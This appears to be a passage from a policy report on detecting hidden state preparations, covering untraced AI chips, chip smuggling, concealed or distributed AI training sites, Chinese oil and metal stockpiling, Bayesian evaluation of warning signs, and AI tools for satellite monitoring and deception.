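Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million belong to unnamed owners in China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners elsewhere. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of these 4.5 million chips, and they judge, rather than calculate, that roughly a million would remain untraced.

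The 20.2 million are almost certainly H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's share at around five million H100-equivalents, or roughly 25 per cent of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Changelog* likewise equates one million H100-equivalents with around 5 per cent of the total. Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips each count as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, so a missing million H100-equivalents would be only about 400,000 of those chips.

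The limit is very loose. The missing million H100-equivalents are ten times Ardovia's stock and almost as many as in Colossus 2, the largest known data centre, which has about 1.1 million. The arithmetic alone therefore can't exclude a secret data centre almost that big. But many different owners probably hold the missing chips, and a site of that size would need hundreds of megawatts, so a secret one is very unlikely.

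Most of the tracing was also fairly easy. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, or about 14.3 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Outside those five companies, roughly one in six H100-equivalents is unaccounted for. Tracing a chip to an owner also doesn't show where it is. When Koopmanschap and Barten did their calculation, Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15 per cent of the total.

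The figures are also going out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock has grown as fast since the end of 2025, and outsiders have traced the same share of it, the missing million is now about 2.5 million.

A government that wants to hide its site can also weaken the physical evidence by putting the equipment underground, generating its own power or choosing cooling that doesn't stand out. Some large sites already lack the usual signs, even though nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet Epoch AI says a single centre can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power.

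For these reasons, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think 100,000 would be difficult to conceal. They describe deliberate concealment as under-investigated. They found too little public evidence to say that hiding such a site would fail, but they did not find that it would work. Better sensors may narrow the uncertainty, because cooling equipment can move heat or spread it out but can't eliminate it. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can measure heat at a resolution of 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists study recommends testing such images on data centres.

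### Smuggled chips

The best evidence on secret purchases comes from China. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to the country since October 2022, but smugglers have brought them in anyway. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled in by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing capacity.

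Epoch AI estimated the total amount of smuggled computing power in two ways. It added up the chips allegedly missing or diverted in known cases, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling to get a median of about 530,000. It also estimated how many dealers sold banned chips inside China and how much each sold, which gave about 700,000. The results are close, but both depend on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumed that journalists and the authorities had noticed about a quarter of the smuggling, partly because detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but the true share could be a tenth or four-fifths.

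Earlier estimates were lower but overlapped with this one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a median of about 140,000.

Smuggling may also explain much of the missing million. The 1.1 million H100-equivalents that Koopmanschap and Barten list for China match an Epoch AI figure that excluded smuggled chips, so the smuggled chips were probably among the 3.4 million with other owners. If so, much of the computing capacity that seems available for a secret data centre is in ordinary Chinese data centres. Epoch AI has since added smuggled chips to its ownership data.

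A few schemes were allegedly as large as Ardovia's. American prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, a server manufacturer, of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment through another company. Epoch AI estimates that this equipment had the computing power of about 141,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but in the indictment prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million of it reached China. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. It is unclear where the other 50,000 went.

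Mismatched trade records can also be a sign of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers may have hidden shipments from Malaysian customs but declared them in China.

These cases suggest that a government could buy 100,000 H100-equivalents before anyone stopped it, but would struggle to keep the purchases secret for five years. Prosecutors and journalists exposed several large schemes within a year or two. Ardovia's purchases might be easier to hide, though. Selling the banned chips isn't illegal inside China, so dealers there advertise and talk to reporters, but Ardovia's suppliers would have no reason to. Ardovia also faces no export ban in this example, so it could spread its orders among ordinary companies, as with the oil.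 But chip suppliers sometimes check on buyers. One broker's $120 million order was big enough that Nvidia sent staff to inspect the installation.

### What a hidden site could do

The table shows how long hidden sites of different sizes would need for a training run of 10²⁶ calculations, about the size of a recent leading run, and for a run a hundredth as large. The times are based on each H100-equivalent performing a third of its theoretical maximum of about 2 × 10¹⁵ calculations a second.

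| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Time for 10²⁴ calculations | Time for 10²⁶ calculations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 6 months | 48 years |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 18 days | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 2 days | 6 months |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 4 hours | 18 days |

By this calculation, a site near the limit of what satellites can find could repeat a leading training run in about half a year. Ardovia's site would need less than three weeks. But these times leave out the earlier experiments, which use far more computing than the final run, and apply only if the engineers already know what to do.

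According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, OpenAI had about 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023 and 1.7 million in 2025. It used roughly half of its 2025 computing for research and training. Ardovia's whole stock would be about an eighth of what OpenAI used for research and training that year, so Ardovia could copy a known method but would probably fall behind a leading company that kept inventing new ones.

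Running a finished model is much easier to hide than training one. If a chatbot reply takes 10¹⁴ calculations and each chip works at only a tenth of its maximum speed, 100 H100-equivalents could produce about 200 replies a second, enough for 1,000 AI agents each making a request every five seconds. Agents usually handle more text than a chatbot does, so the true number might be closer to 100. That would still be a large planning staff working day and night, and the chips would fit in the container that satellites can't identify.

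The planning side of Ardovia's strategy is therefore almost impossible to detect from its computers. But secretly building a leading model takes so much more hardware that a rival has a reasonable chance of noticing.

That chance will probably shrink. Better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given level of ability, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that an agreement would have to lower its limits to keep up. Some proposals they compare would already ban training runs above 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ calculations. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents, which would look like a small hospital from space, could exceed the lower limit in less than three weeks.

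### Training spread over many small sites

A government might avoid building a large data centre by linking many small ones. In distributed training, each site trains on a different part of the data, then the sites combine their results and continue. Every site could be too small to recognise in satellite images or below the size that an agreement requires members to report.

The main technical obstacle is communication between sites. If a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each takes up two bytes, one full copy is 16,000 gigabits. Sending it takes about 11 minutes over a connection of 25 gigabits a second, and almost four and a half hours at one gigabit a second. Chips in a single data centre can exchange results every few seconds. Training distributed across sites has to exchange results less often or in smaller amounts, and researchers have yet to try it at the scale of the largest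 models.

Concern about hidden computing capacity has changed a proposed agreement. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, had proposed that states register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that the proposal already prohibited linking smaller clusters for training, but that a violator could have hidden thousands of chips in clusters below the limit and, if caught with one, denied that it was part of a larger operation.

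MIRI built a simulator that uses published experiments to predict how well distributed training would work at larger scales. It then added a memory limit, equal to the memory of 16 H100 chips, to reduce the number of chips that could stay unregistered at each site. MIRI estimates that this limit would nearly double the cost of secretly training a leading model and require five times as many sites.

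MIRI argues that the agreement would then expose any such operation. States would locate most existing chips at the start, leaving few for a cheater to gather. The network would need tens of thousands of sites, and technicians would have to visit each one. The agreement would protect technicians who reported the network, and inspectors who found one site might discover its links to the others.

The argument about chips is the strongest. Spreading 100,000 H100-equivalents around the country hides the buildings, but Ardovia still has to buy the same number of chips. However, the strength of this argument depends on how many of the existing chips states can find, and outsiders have lost track of roughly a million H100-equivalents.

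The argument about technicians applies less strongly to a government than to a company. MIRI is right that nobody could guarantee that all the technicians would keep quiet, but a government may accept some risk. If the network employed 2,000 technicians, Grimes's formula would give a 4 per cent chance of exposure in five years at his lower leak rate and 32 per cent at a rate ten times higher. The government could also tell the technicians that they were maintaining equipment for a phone company, much as Soviet officials misled Biopreparat's staff. Foreign inspectors and a promise of asylum would raise the risk of exposure by an unknown amount.

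MIRI's estimate of tens of thousands of sites also depends on its very low size limit. Ardovia's agreement covers only large data centres. If the agreement ignored sites below 1,000 H100-equivalents, Ardovia would need only about a hundred such sites and far fewer technicians. Sending data between the sites would still slow training, and the network traffic might reveal them.

Distance matters much less when running a model, because separate copies can answer separate questions without exchanging data. Ardovia could put ten planning systems in ten ministries, each with its own chips, and lose almost no speed.

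### A declared building with a hidden use

Ardovia could also report its data centre and hide only what it does there. It might describe the site as a national research centre, sell some of the computing time to universities and use the rest for military planning. Satellite images would confirm that the building existed, but not whether the chips were being used to forecast the weather or to plan how to survive a blockade.

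Outsiders often don't know who is using the chips, even at openly commercial sites. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks who owns chips rather than who uses them, because most leading AI developers rent theirs. Contracts for individual buildings are often secret. To find out what the chips are doing, another state would need a source inside, access to the records, or an agreement that lets it inspect the site.

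Like an open programme to prepare for supply shocks, this would be a form of hedging. Ardovia would give up secrecy about how much computing capacity it has, but it would avoid the risk of someone discovering a secret building that would be hard to explain.

Ardovia could even do without a building by renting computers abroad through ordinary companies. But the foreign provider would keep records of the account, and Ardovia could lose its connection as soon as the blockade began.

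## What do economic indicators reveal about hidden preparations?

Ardovia could rent computers abroad, but its extra oil has to be within reach when the blockade begins, and importing it will change Ardovia's trade figures. China is the best real example. It has spent years buying more crude oil than it uses, and it hasn't published the size of its stocks since 2017. Outsiders can estimate those stocks to within a few hundred million barrels, but they can only guess their purpose.

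### The oil balance

For crude oil, the material balance is:

oil added to storage = production + imports − exports − oil that refineries process

China exports hardly any crude, so estimates of its stockpiling usually leave exports out. S&P Global (2026) took the other three figures from official Chinese data for January to November 2025. China produced 4.35 million barrels a day and imported 11.45 million, while its refineries processed 14.82 million. That leaves 0.98 million barrels a day unprocessed, or about 327 million over the 334 days. In eleven months, China apparently stored nearly twice as much oil as Ardovia hopes to collect in three years.

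The 327 million barrels is a small difference between large numbers, so minor errors in those numbers matter. If refineries processed 1 per cent more than they reported, about 50 million of those barrels never went into storage. If each of the three figures had an independent error of about 2 per cent, the result would typically be off by nearly 130 million barrels.

The sum also gives only the change in stocks, so it doesn't show how much oil China started with, where the oil is or who controls it. It covers only crude, so if a refinery turns a barrel into diesel and the army stores the diesel, the barrel counts as used. Some foreign oil is also stored in Chinese tanks without counting as an import. According to the US Energy Information Administration's *China, the United States, and Japan hold most strategic oil inventories* (2026), Iran reportedly keeps crude in bonded storage in China,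 where goods wait before they clear customs.

The method should work better on Ardovia, which burns a million barrels a day and would be importing an extra 160,000. With independent errors of 2 per cent in its import and refinery figures, the balance would be off by only about 30,000 barrels a day. But Ardovia publishes these figures itself and could falsify them. Its neighbours could check the imports by tracking tankers, though checking how much oil the refineries had used would be much harder.

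### Reading the tanks from space

Satellites offer another way to measure the oil. Many large crude tanks have a roof that floats on the oil and sinks as the tank empties. *Using Satellite Data to Crack the Great Wall of Secrecy* (Collins and Hung, 2018) explains that software can work out how full the tanks are from the shadows on these roofs. Radar satellites can measure the roofs' movement without shadows. At times in 2017, the satellite data company Orbital Insight put China's stocks at more than three times the figure from the state news agency Xinhua, a gap of over 500 million barrels, but Xinhua counted only oil in commercial tanks.

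In late October 2025, the data firm Kayrros put China's observable oil stocks at 1.2 billion barrels, according to The Economist's *China stockpiles oil, metals and food*. EIA estimated nearly 1.4 billion for December. Two more months of buying and oil in underground caverns, which satellites can't observe, could explain much of the gap. The buying would have added about 60 million barrels, and Hickin (2026), in *Inside China’s crude oil stockpiling black box*, puts the caverns' capacity at 100 to 150 million. But the two estimates don't really confirm each other, because EIA used data from Kayrros, among others.

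Estimates of how fast the stocks grew in 2025 differ much more. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Where China Gets Its Oil* cites a figure from the consultancy Rystad Energy that is less than half of EIA's.

| Estimate | Period in 2025 | Barrels added per day | Total added |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIA | Whole year | 1.1 million | about 400 million |
| Official data, from S&P Global | January to November | 0.98 million | 327 million |
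| Rystad Energy | Whole year | 0.43 million | about 157 million |
| Kayrros, observable stocks | Early February to late October | about 0.4 million | 110 million |

Kayrros counted only oil it could observe, while the balance from official data counts as stored any oil that refineries didn't report using. The two methods differ by roughly 200 million barrels a year, which is more than the known caverns could hold even if they had all started empty. Either China has more storage that satellites can't measure, such as unknown caverns or tanks with fixed roofs, or its refineries used more oil than they reported.

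*Bucking the trend*, by the cargo-tracking company Kpler, describes a similar puzzle. Kpler calculated that between September 2025 and February 2026 China received 780,000 barrels of oil a day more than the company could account for, or about 140 million barrels in total. Kpler thinks it may have underestimated either how much refineries used or how much stocks grew.

The caverns aren't necessarily meant to hide anything. Collins and Hung cite South Korean figures suggesting that caverns cost over 60 per cent less to build per barrel of capacity than above-ground tanks. Caverns are also harder to bomb. Radar images can show a cavern under construction, as the imaging company Ursa Space has demonstrated, but not how full it is afterwards.

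Estimates also depend on whether they include companies' oil. EIA thinks the Chinese government held about 360 million barrels in December 2025, less than the 413 million in the American government's reserve. Companies held China's other billion or so barrels. EIA includes this oil because Beijing has reportedly told state oil companies since 2024 to add emergency supplies to their commercial stocks. When The Economist says China's stocks are triple America's reserves, it compares all of China's observable oil with only the American government's. If the comparison includes companies' oil in both countries, China has about 1.7 times as much as America.

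### Why China bought the oil

Several motives could explain China's oil purchases, and all of them could be true at once. Axios' *China stockpiled huge amounts of oil before Iran war* cites three from the Oxford Institute for Energy Studies: relatively low prices, a growing risk of sanctions and other disruptions, and a new energy law that requires companies to hold more reserves. The Straits Times' *While the world scrambles for oil, China sits on full tanks* (2026) adds that China wanted to reduce its trade surplus and hold fewer foreign assets that Western governments could freeze, as they froze Russia's in 2022. The Economist mentions that some people see the purchases as preparation for an invasion of Taiwan.

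The law took effect in January 2025. Oil & Gas Journal's *China's energy reforms spur commercial crude stockpiling* reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) found that most of the growth in stocks was at commercial sites, with only modest additions to the government's reserve. This pattern would appear whether companies were obeying the law or the government was using their tanks to prepare for a war.

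Prices offer a partial test, because a bargain hunter stops buying sooner than a government preparing for a war. China imported an average of 12 million barrels of crude oil a day in the second half of 2025, when prices were at their lowest that year (Troderman, 2026, *China's crude oil imports fell in the second quarter*). The timing looks like bargain hunting, but many analysts expected oil to be $10 to $20 a barrel cheaper in 2026. A patient bargain hunter would have waited for those prices, while a government that feared a blockade might have bought anyway.

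The IEA estimated that China accounted for over 90 per cent of the world's measurable oil stockpiling in the second quarter of 2025. But professional traders at a conference in Singapore agreed only that China had room to store more, and nobody knew how long it would keep buying (Taipei Times, 2025).

### The Hormuz test

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The war largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's crude oil and refined fuels had passed. The closure was a rare test of China's oil stockpiles.

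China cut its oil imports by far more than most analysts thought possible. In ChinaTalk's *China and the Iran War Oil Shock That Wasn’t*, oil analyst Rory Johnston puts the drop at five million barrels a day from the pre-war rate. He had expected oil to reach $150 or even $200 a barrel. He knew China had huge stocks, but not that it could import so much less without any obvious effect on traffic or the economy.

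The Center on Global Energy Policy's *How China Is Managing Lower Oil Imports* compares official figures for the second quarter of 2026 with those for the same months of 2025, which gives a smaller drop in imports of 3.5 million barrels a day. Refineries processed 1.6 million barrels a day less. China covered most of the other 1.9 million by no longer adding to its stocks, which had been growing by 1.57 million barrels a day in 2025. It withdrew only 0.36 million barrels a day from storage, or about 33 million over the quarter. By this measure, China used less than 3 per cent of its stored oil in the first months of the crisis.

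Johnston still couldn't account for two million of the five million barrels a day. By his figures, refineries accounted for the other three million, and China's visible tanks were fuller than on 1 March until shortly before the interview in July. He suspects that China drew on its caverns and on hidden stocks of petrol, diesel and jet fuel. Part of the missing two million is probably oil that China had been putting into storage before the war. If it was still storing 1.1 million barrels a day in February, its 2025 average, it needed only another 0.9 million from stocks Johnston couldn't see.

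Hidden fuel stocks might also explain why traffic barely changed, but there are other possibilities. China cut its exports of petrol, diesel and jet fuel by about 60 per cent, which kept roughly half a million barrels a day at home. S&P Global also reports that unlicensed fuel sales have grown since the war began, so official data may understate how much fuel drivers burned.

For July, one way of measuring crude stocks showed a rise and the other a fall. Russell (2026), in *China Taps Crude Inventories ... Again*, used official data to calculate a surplus of 210,000 barrels a day. Breakwave Advisors' *Sixth month into the war* reports that stocks fell by a million barrels a day, the largest monthly fall since February 2023.

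Estimates of the total have also moved further apart. EIA's figure for the second quarter was 1.49 billion barrels, according to EconoTimes' *China’s Seaborne Crude Imports Fell About 5.5 Million Barrels a Day*. In October the analytics company Vortexa estimated that China had used about 147 million barrels since the war began and had 1.09 billion left, according to Sputnik's *媒体：中国炼油厂10月将更多地使用进口原料* (2026), citing Bloomberg. Even if China used all 147 million after the second quarter, the two estimates differ by more than 250 million barrels. Ardovia's whole secret stockpile would fit in that gap, so a country of China's size could hide a similar one without elaborate concealment.

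The crisis revealed less about China's purpose. In 2023, Johnston noticed that China seemed to be using more fuel than was plausible for its weak economy, and he wondered whether it was secretly storing some. At the time, he mainly suspected that it was preparing to attack Taiwan. He now thinks it may have been preparing for a crisis like the one in Hormuz. But diesel stored for one emergency is just as useful in another, and China could have had both in mind.

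If Ardovia cut its imports sharply during a supply shock and life went on as normal, its neighbours would suspect a hidden reserve. To hide the reserve, it would have to keep buying at high prices as if it had nothing in storage.

### The reserve as leverage

A big oil reserve can also give a government influence abroad. China lowered oil prices for everyone else in 2026 by importing less. An analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence told Axios (*The China surprise*, 2026) that oil would otherwise almost certainly have been significantly more expensive. China could presumably also raise prices by rushing to refill its tanks at a bad moment.

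*China's strategic petroleum reserve as a geoeconomic tool* (Arciniegas Rueda, van Soest and Patel, 2026) examines how China might use its reserve over the next five years. The researchers, who work for RAND, an American research organisation, listed six factors that might encourage China to use the reserve for strategic ends and six that might hold it back, then drafted eight scenarios. Four RAND experts on economics, China and international relations discussed the scenarios, and the researchers narrowed them down to three.

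The experts thought China would most likely be cautious, releasing oil sparingly and putting its own energy security first. They also considered it highly realistic that China would send oil to particular provinces or industries with severe shortages. They thought electric vehicles and renewable power might reduce China's need for oil over the next two decades and free the reserve for more assertive use abroad.

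Four colleagues' opinions are weak evidence, and the exercise didn't cover whether China intends to use its oil this way. But China's actions so far fit the cautious scenario. It held its first public auction of reserve oil in September 2021, and Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues put the amount at about 7.4 million barrels, roughly half a day's supply for China's refineries. The government said the sale was meant to relieve companies facing high prices. In 2026 it again seems to have been slow to use its own reserves. The Straits Times' *China taps commercial oil stocks to help weather Iran war shock* (2026) reported in June that China had started drawing on commercial stocks, but that weaker demand had made a bigger difference.

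Keeping a reserve secret limits the leverage it gives a government. Two of the uses that Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues consider, deterring other countries and signalling resolve, work only if others know about the reserve. If Ardovia revealed its 180 million barrels, its neighbour might decide that a blockade was pointless. Hiding them keeps the advantage of surprise but may bring on the blockade that Ardovia is preparing for.

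### Gold

In July 2015, China's central bank announced that it held 1,658 tonnes of gold, after reporting 1,054 tonnes for six years. The extra 604 tonnes was worth about $23 billion, nearly twice as much as Ardovia's oil, but would fit in a cube just over three metres high.

Analysts try to use other countries' trade data to estimate how much gold China's central bank buys. Britain, Switzerland and Hong Kong publish their gold exports, so an analyst can add their shipments to China to what Chinese mines produce, then subtract what jewellers and private investors seem to have bought. The central bank may have bought the rest. The size of the bars can also help identify the buyer, because central banks usually hold bars of about 12.5 kilograms and private Chinese buyers prefer much smaller ones.

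In April 2015, Bloomberg Intelligence estimated from trade and production data that China's central bank might have 3,510 tonnes of gold. That was more than twice what the bank announced three months later. Perhaps jewellers and investors had bought more than the analysts assumed, or perhaps the bank disclosed only part of its gold. Outsiders can't tell which, because satellite images don't show what is inside a vault.

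The purpose of gold purchases is just as unclear. A central bank that expects sanctions after a war has good reason to buy gold that no foreign government can freeze. So does one that merely saw Russia's reserves frozen, or that thinks the dollar will fall.

### Metals as a warning of war

Intelligence services have long treated metal stockpiles as a possible sign of war, because armies need copper for ammunition and many other metals for aircraft and electronics. Wischer (2024) traces this idea through the Cold War in *Statement for the Record*, a submission to a US congressional commission. In 1979, RAND suggested that the Soviet Union might stockpile minerals and increase its imports before a war. In a 1984 National Intelligence Estimate, US intelligence agencies said that "stockpiling in unusual quantities" could be an especially noticeable sign of war preparations by the Soviet Union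 and its allies.

Wischer's best example is Germany before 1939. Germany began hiding its metal consumption in 1935, but American government specialists could still calculate a material balance for copper by adding production and imports and subtracting exports. For 1937 and 1938, the result was far more copper than German industry could have used. The specialists correctly concluded in 1939 that Germany had almost certainly built up a large stockpile. When Germany invaded Poland, it had enough copper for nearly nine months of war. But the passage Wischer quotes, in which the specialists described the copper as preparation for war, dates from 1940, after the war had started.

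Wischer proposes three signs that China is stockpiling metal for strategic reasons: it buys metal when its own producers don't need help, its apparent consumption is much higher than its real consumption, or its imports jump. At least one of these signs appeared in 2025. Tom Price, an analyst at the bank Panmure Liberum, told The Economist that metal imports had soared while the industries that use metal had slumped. He estimated that in 20 months China had stored copper equal to 20 per cent of a year's demand, zinc equal to 50 per cent and nickel equal to 108 per cent. These figures aren't clear evidence of preparation for war, because copper, the metal Wischer singles out as strategic, had the smallest build-up relative to demand, and China has often bought zinc to support its producers.

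Wischer's two historical examples, Germany and Japan, both attacked other countries. Judging how useful stockpiling is as a warning sign also requires counting the countries that stockpiled and stayed at peace. The Soviet Union and its allies stockpiled but never attacked Western Europe. The United States stockpiled metals in the 1950s because it feared a war, not because it planned to start one. China bought copper in 2020 to protect itself from pandemic disruption, and the Soviet Union bought grain in 1972 because of a bad harvest.

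Wischer also warns that if no stockpiling is visible, China may have already reached its targets. That is possible, but an analyst can't treat both stockpiling and its absence as warnings, because if seeing a stockpile raises the estimated probability of war, seeing none has to lower it. Wischer advises analysts to look at China's military activity before drawing conclusions from its metal stockpiling.

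### How much a warning sign is worth

Suppose a country has a 3 per cent chance of starting a war in the coming year. Suppose too that unusual stockpiling comes before 80 per cent of wars but also happens in 30 per cent of peaceful years. These figures are invented because nobody has a reliable count.

In 1,000 such years, 30 would lead to war, and the sign would appear in 24 of them. The other 970 would be peaceful, but the sign would still appear in 291 of those. An analyst who expected war whenever the sign appeared would therefore be right 24 times out of 315, or 7.6 per cent of the time, and the rest would be false alarms.

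The same result comes from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds of war after seeing the sign = odds before × (0.8 / 0.3)

Before any stockpiling is observed, the odds of war are 3 to 97. Observing it multiplies those odds by about 2.7, because stockpiling is about 2.7 times as common before wars as in peaceful years. The size of the stockpile matters only if large stockpiles are especially rare in peacetime.

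Analysts gain most by looking for signs with few innocent explanations. If the sign above appeared in 3 per cent of peaceful years instead of 30, the probability of war after seeing it would rise from 7.6 to 45 per cent. If it instead appeared before every war, the probability would rise only to 9.3 per cent. Wischer suggests watching unalloyed beryllium metal, which has mainly military uses. Buying copper while prices are high and factories are closing would also be more suspicious than buying it in a slump.

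A 7.6 per cent chance of war is still two and a half times the base rate. That would justify a neighbour tracking Ardovia's tankers more closely or filling its own oil reserve, which would be useful even without a war. Calling up the army would go too far, because Ardovia might conclude that it was about to be attacked.

### Signs that share a cause

Analysts rarely rely on one sign, and a long list of weak signs can look almost conclusive. If two signs were each as good as the one above and were unrelated to each other in both wartime and peacetime, an analyst could multiply the odds by 2.7 twice, raising the probability of war from 3 to 18 per cent. A third such sign would raise it to 37 per cent, and five would raise it to 81 per cent.

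Economic signs are seldom so independent. When oil is cheap, a country's imports rise, its storage tanks fill up and its companies build more of them. Suppose the second sign follows the first 90 per cent of the time before a war and 80 per cent of the time in a peaceful year. The second sign then multiplies the odds by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, which raises the probability from 7.6 to about 8.5 per cent, rather than to the 18 per cent that independent signs would give.

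Collins (2024), in *Energy Stockpiling as A China Strategic Warning Indicator*, notes that Germany nearly doubled its coal production between 1933 and the invasion of Poland. Germany was rearming, but it was also recovering from the Depression, which would have raised coal production, metal imports and electricity use even under a peaceful government. An analyst in 1936 who counted these as three separate warnings would have reached the right conclusion about Germany through poor reasoning, which would also have led to false alarms about other countries that were recovering at the same time.

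Estimates can also agree because they share data or assumptions. If EIA, Kayrros and Vortexa all report that China's oil stocks are rising, that is weaker evidence than three independent estimates would be. EIA draws on the other two, and a mistake about how many tanks China has could affect all three.

A sign that cheap oil doesn't explain is much stronger evidence. American officials said Russia was moving blood supplies and field hospitals towards the border before it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Suppose such a move comes before half of all wars but happens in only 2 per cent of peaceful years, whatever the price of oil. Seeing one would multiply the odds of war by 25 and, added to the two oil signs, raise its probability from 8.5 to about 70 per cent.

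Ardovia's neighbours may see it import more, build new storage tanks and pass a law about reserves for hard winters. Stockpiling for winter would explain all three, so together they are little more alarming than any one of them. An order for landing craft would be more alarming, because winter stockpiling wouldn't explain it.

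## Does AI help the side that hides more than the side that searches?

Ardovia's neighbours would learn from an order for landing craft only if somebody found it among thousands of tenders, cargo records and satellite photographs. AI can read that material much faster than people can. But Ardovia can also use AI to plan with fewer people, produce false records or fool its neighbours' software. Nobody has measured who gains more. The evidence suggests that AI gives searchers the advantage in finding large objects, such as oil tanks, but gives the government the advantage in hiding what the oil is for.

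### Finding ships and watching ports

Large ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and Ardovia could order its 90 extra tankers to turn theirs off. Radar satellites would still detect them, even at night and through cloud. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, 2026) describes a program trained to find ships in radar images and estimate their tonnage. Tonnage matters because cargo ships on international voyages need a transponder only if they are above 300 gross tons.

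On a standard set of test images, the program had an F1 score of 85.7 per cent. F1 measures accuracy and falls when a program misses ships or reports ships that aren't there. On a separate set of images, the score was 79.6 per cent. If the two kinds of error were equally common, the program missed about one ship in five in that set, and about one in five of its detections was false.

The tonnage estimates were off by 14 per cent on average when the researchers supplied each ship's true length and width, but by 58 per cent when the program had to measure the ship itself. An error that large could put a small ship on the wrong side of the 300-ton limit, but not a supertanker, which is several hundred times the limit.

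A tanker sailing without a transponder is weaker evidence than it seems, though. *Watching Trade from Space* (Jung, 2026) cites an estimate that such ships carry around two-fifths of recorded seaborne crude oil. Most of this trade is related to sanctions.

Jung's own method estimates how much trade a port handles, partly from radar images. Software compares successive images and adds up the changes, such as ships leaving and containers moving. It combines this total with the port's lights at night and a list of its features. After training on American ports, the software ranked 113 European ports by how much trade they handled. The correlation with the true ranking was 0.58, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. For American ports, each tested with software trained on the others, it was 0.71. The method works better for arriving cargo than departing cargo, probably because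 unloaded goods stay in the port longer.

Jung also tried the method on Russia, where activity at Baltic and Black Sea ports vanished from transponder records after the 2022 sanctions but still showed up on radar. The radar measure more than doubled relative to the transponder record, so turning off transponders doesn't hide a busy port. But Jung's method ranks ports and doesn't measure how many tonnes they handle, so it would probably miss a 16 per cent rise in Ardovia's oil imports.

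### False alarms and missing examples

Software that searches a whole country has to be right almost everywhere. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) gives a rare measured rate of false alarms. Its program searched 20,000 satellite scenes, each 120 kilometres across, where NASA expected few methane leaks. The program reported 1,158 leaks that the researchers couldn't confirm, a rate they estimated at about 0.07 per scene. Some of these leaks may be real, so the true rate is probably lower.

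Suppose Ardovia covers 300,000 square kilometres, about the size of Italy, or 21 scenes. A program equally accurate at spotting new fuel depots would raise about 1.5 false alarms per search of the country, or 76 a year if it searched weekly. A few analysts could check that many. But methane absorbs light in a distinctive way, which probably makes it easier to recognise than a fuel depot.

Even a known site can be difficult to monitor. *Adaptive Block-Based Change-Point Detection for Sparse Spatially Clustered Data* (2025) describes an attempt to date new construction above an underground centrifuge plant at Natanz, in Iran, using nearly five years of satellite images. Each image had fewer than 24,000 pixels. Clouds and other variation changed the images over time, while the construction changed only a few pixels in unknown locations.

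Searchers also need examples to train their software on. Allison and Herzog note that the organisation preparing to enforce the nuclear test ban uses machine learning to tell explosions from earthquakes, by combining ground vibrations, sound waves and traces of radioactivity. Earthquakes provide plenty of training data, but very few covert programmes are known. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, reports that some attempts to find nuclear weapons activity in news articles missed risks that experts already knew about.

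AI agents may be most useful for joining these tools together. The Star's *China unveils AI system to automate satellite targeting and surveillance* (2026) describes a system in which a language model takes a request to analyse a port, splits it into tasks such as finding ships and predicting traffic, and gives them to other programs. The National (2025) reports that the American company Vantor offers a product that can flag unusual activity at hundreds of places at once. These are the developers' descriptions, not test results. If they are accurate, Ardovia's neighbours could watch all its ports and tank farms without hiring hundreds of image analysts, and keep their experts for unusual cases.

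### False evidence and fooled software

Besides reducing the number of people who know a secret, AI could replace some of their skill. Allison and Herzog think the biggest change could be in tacit knowledge, the know-how people usually learn only on the job. If a model can guide a less experienced team, a rival has fewer specialists to watch.

AI can also produce false evidence. Opinio Juris' *Law of Armed Conflict Implications of AI Induced Fog of War* (2026) lists fake text and audio messages, deepfakes, and false radar, sound and heat signals meant for other machines. One purpose of these fakes is to waste the searchers' time. If Ardovia's neighbours receive 20 leads a month and can investigate 10, a real lead has a one in two chance of being investigated. If fakes raise the number of leads to 200 and the neighbours can't tell them apart from real ones, the chance falls to one in 20.

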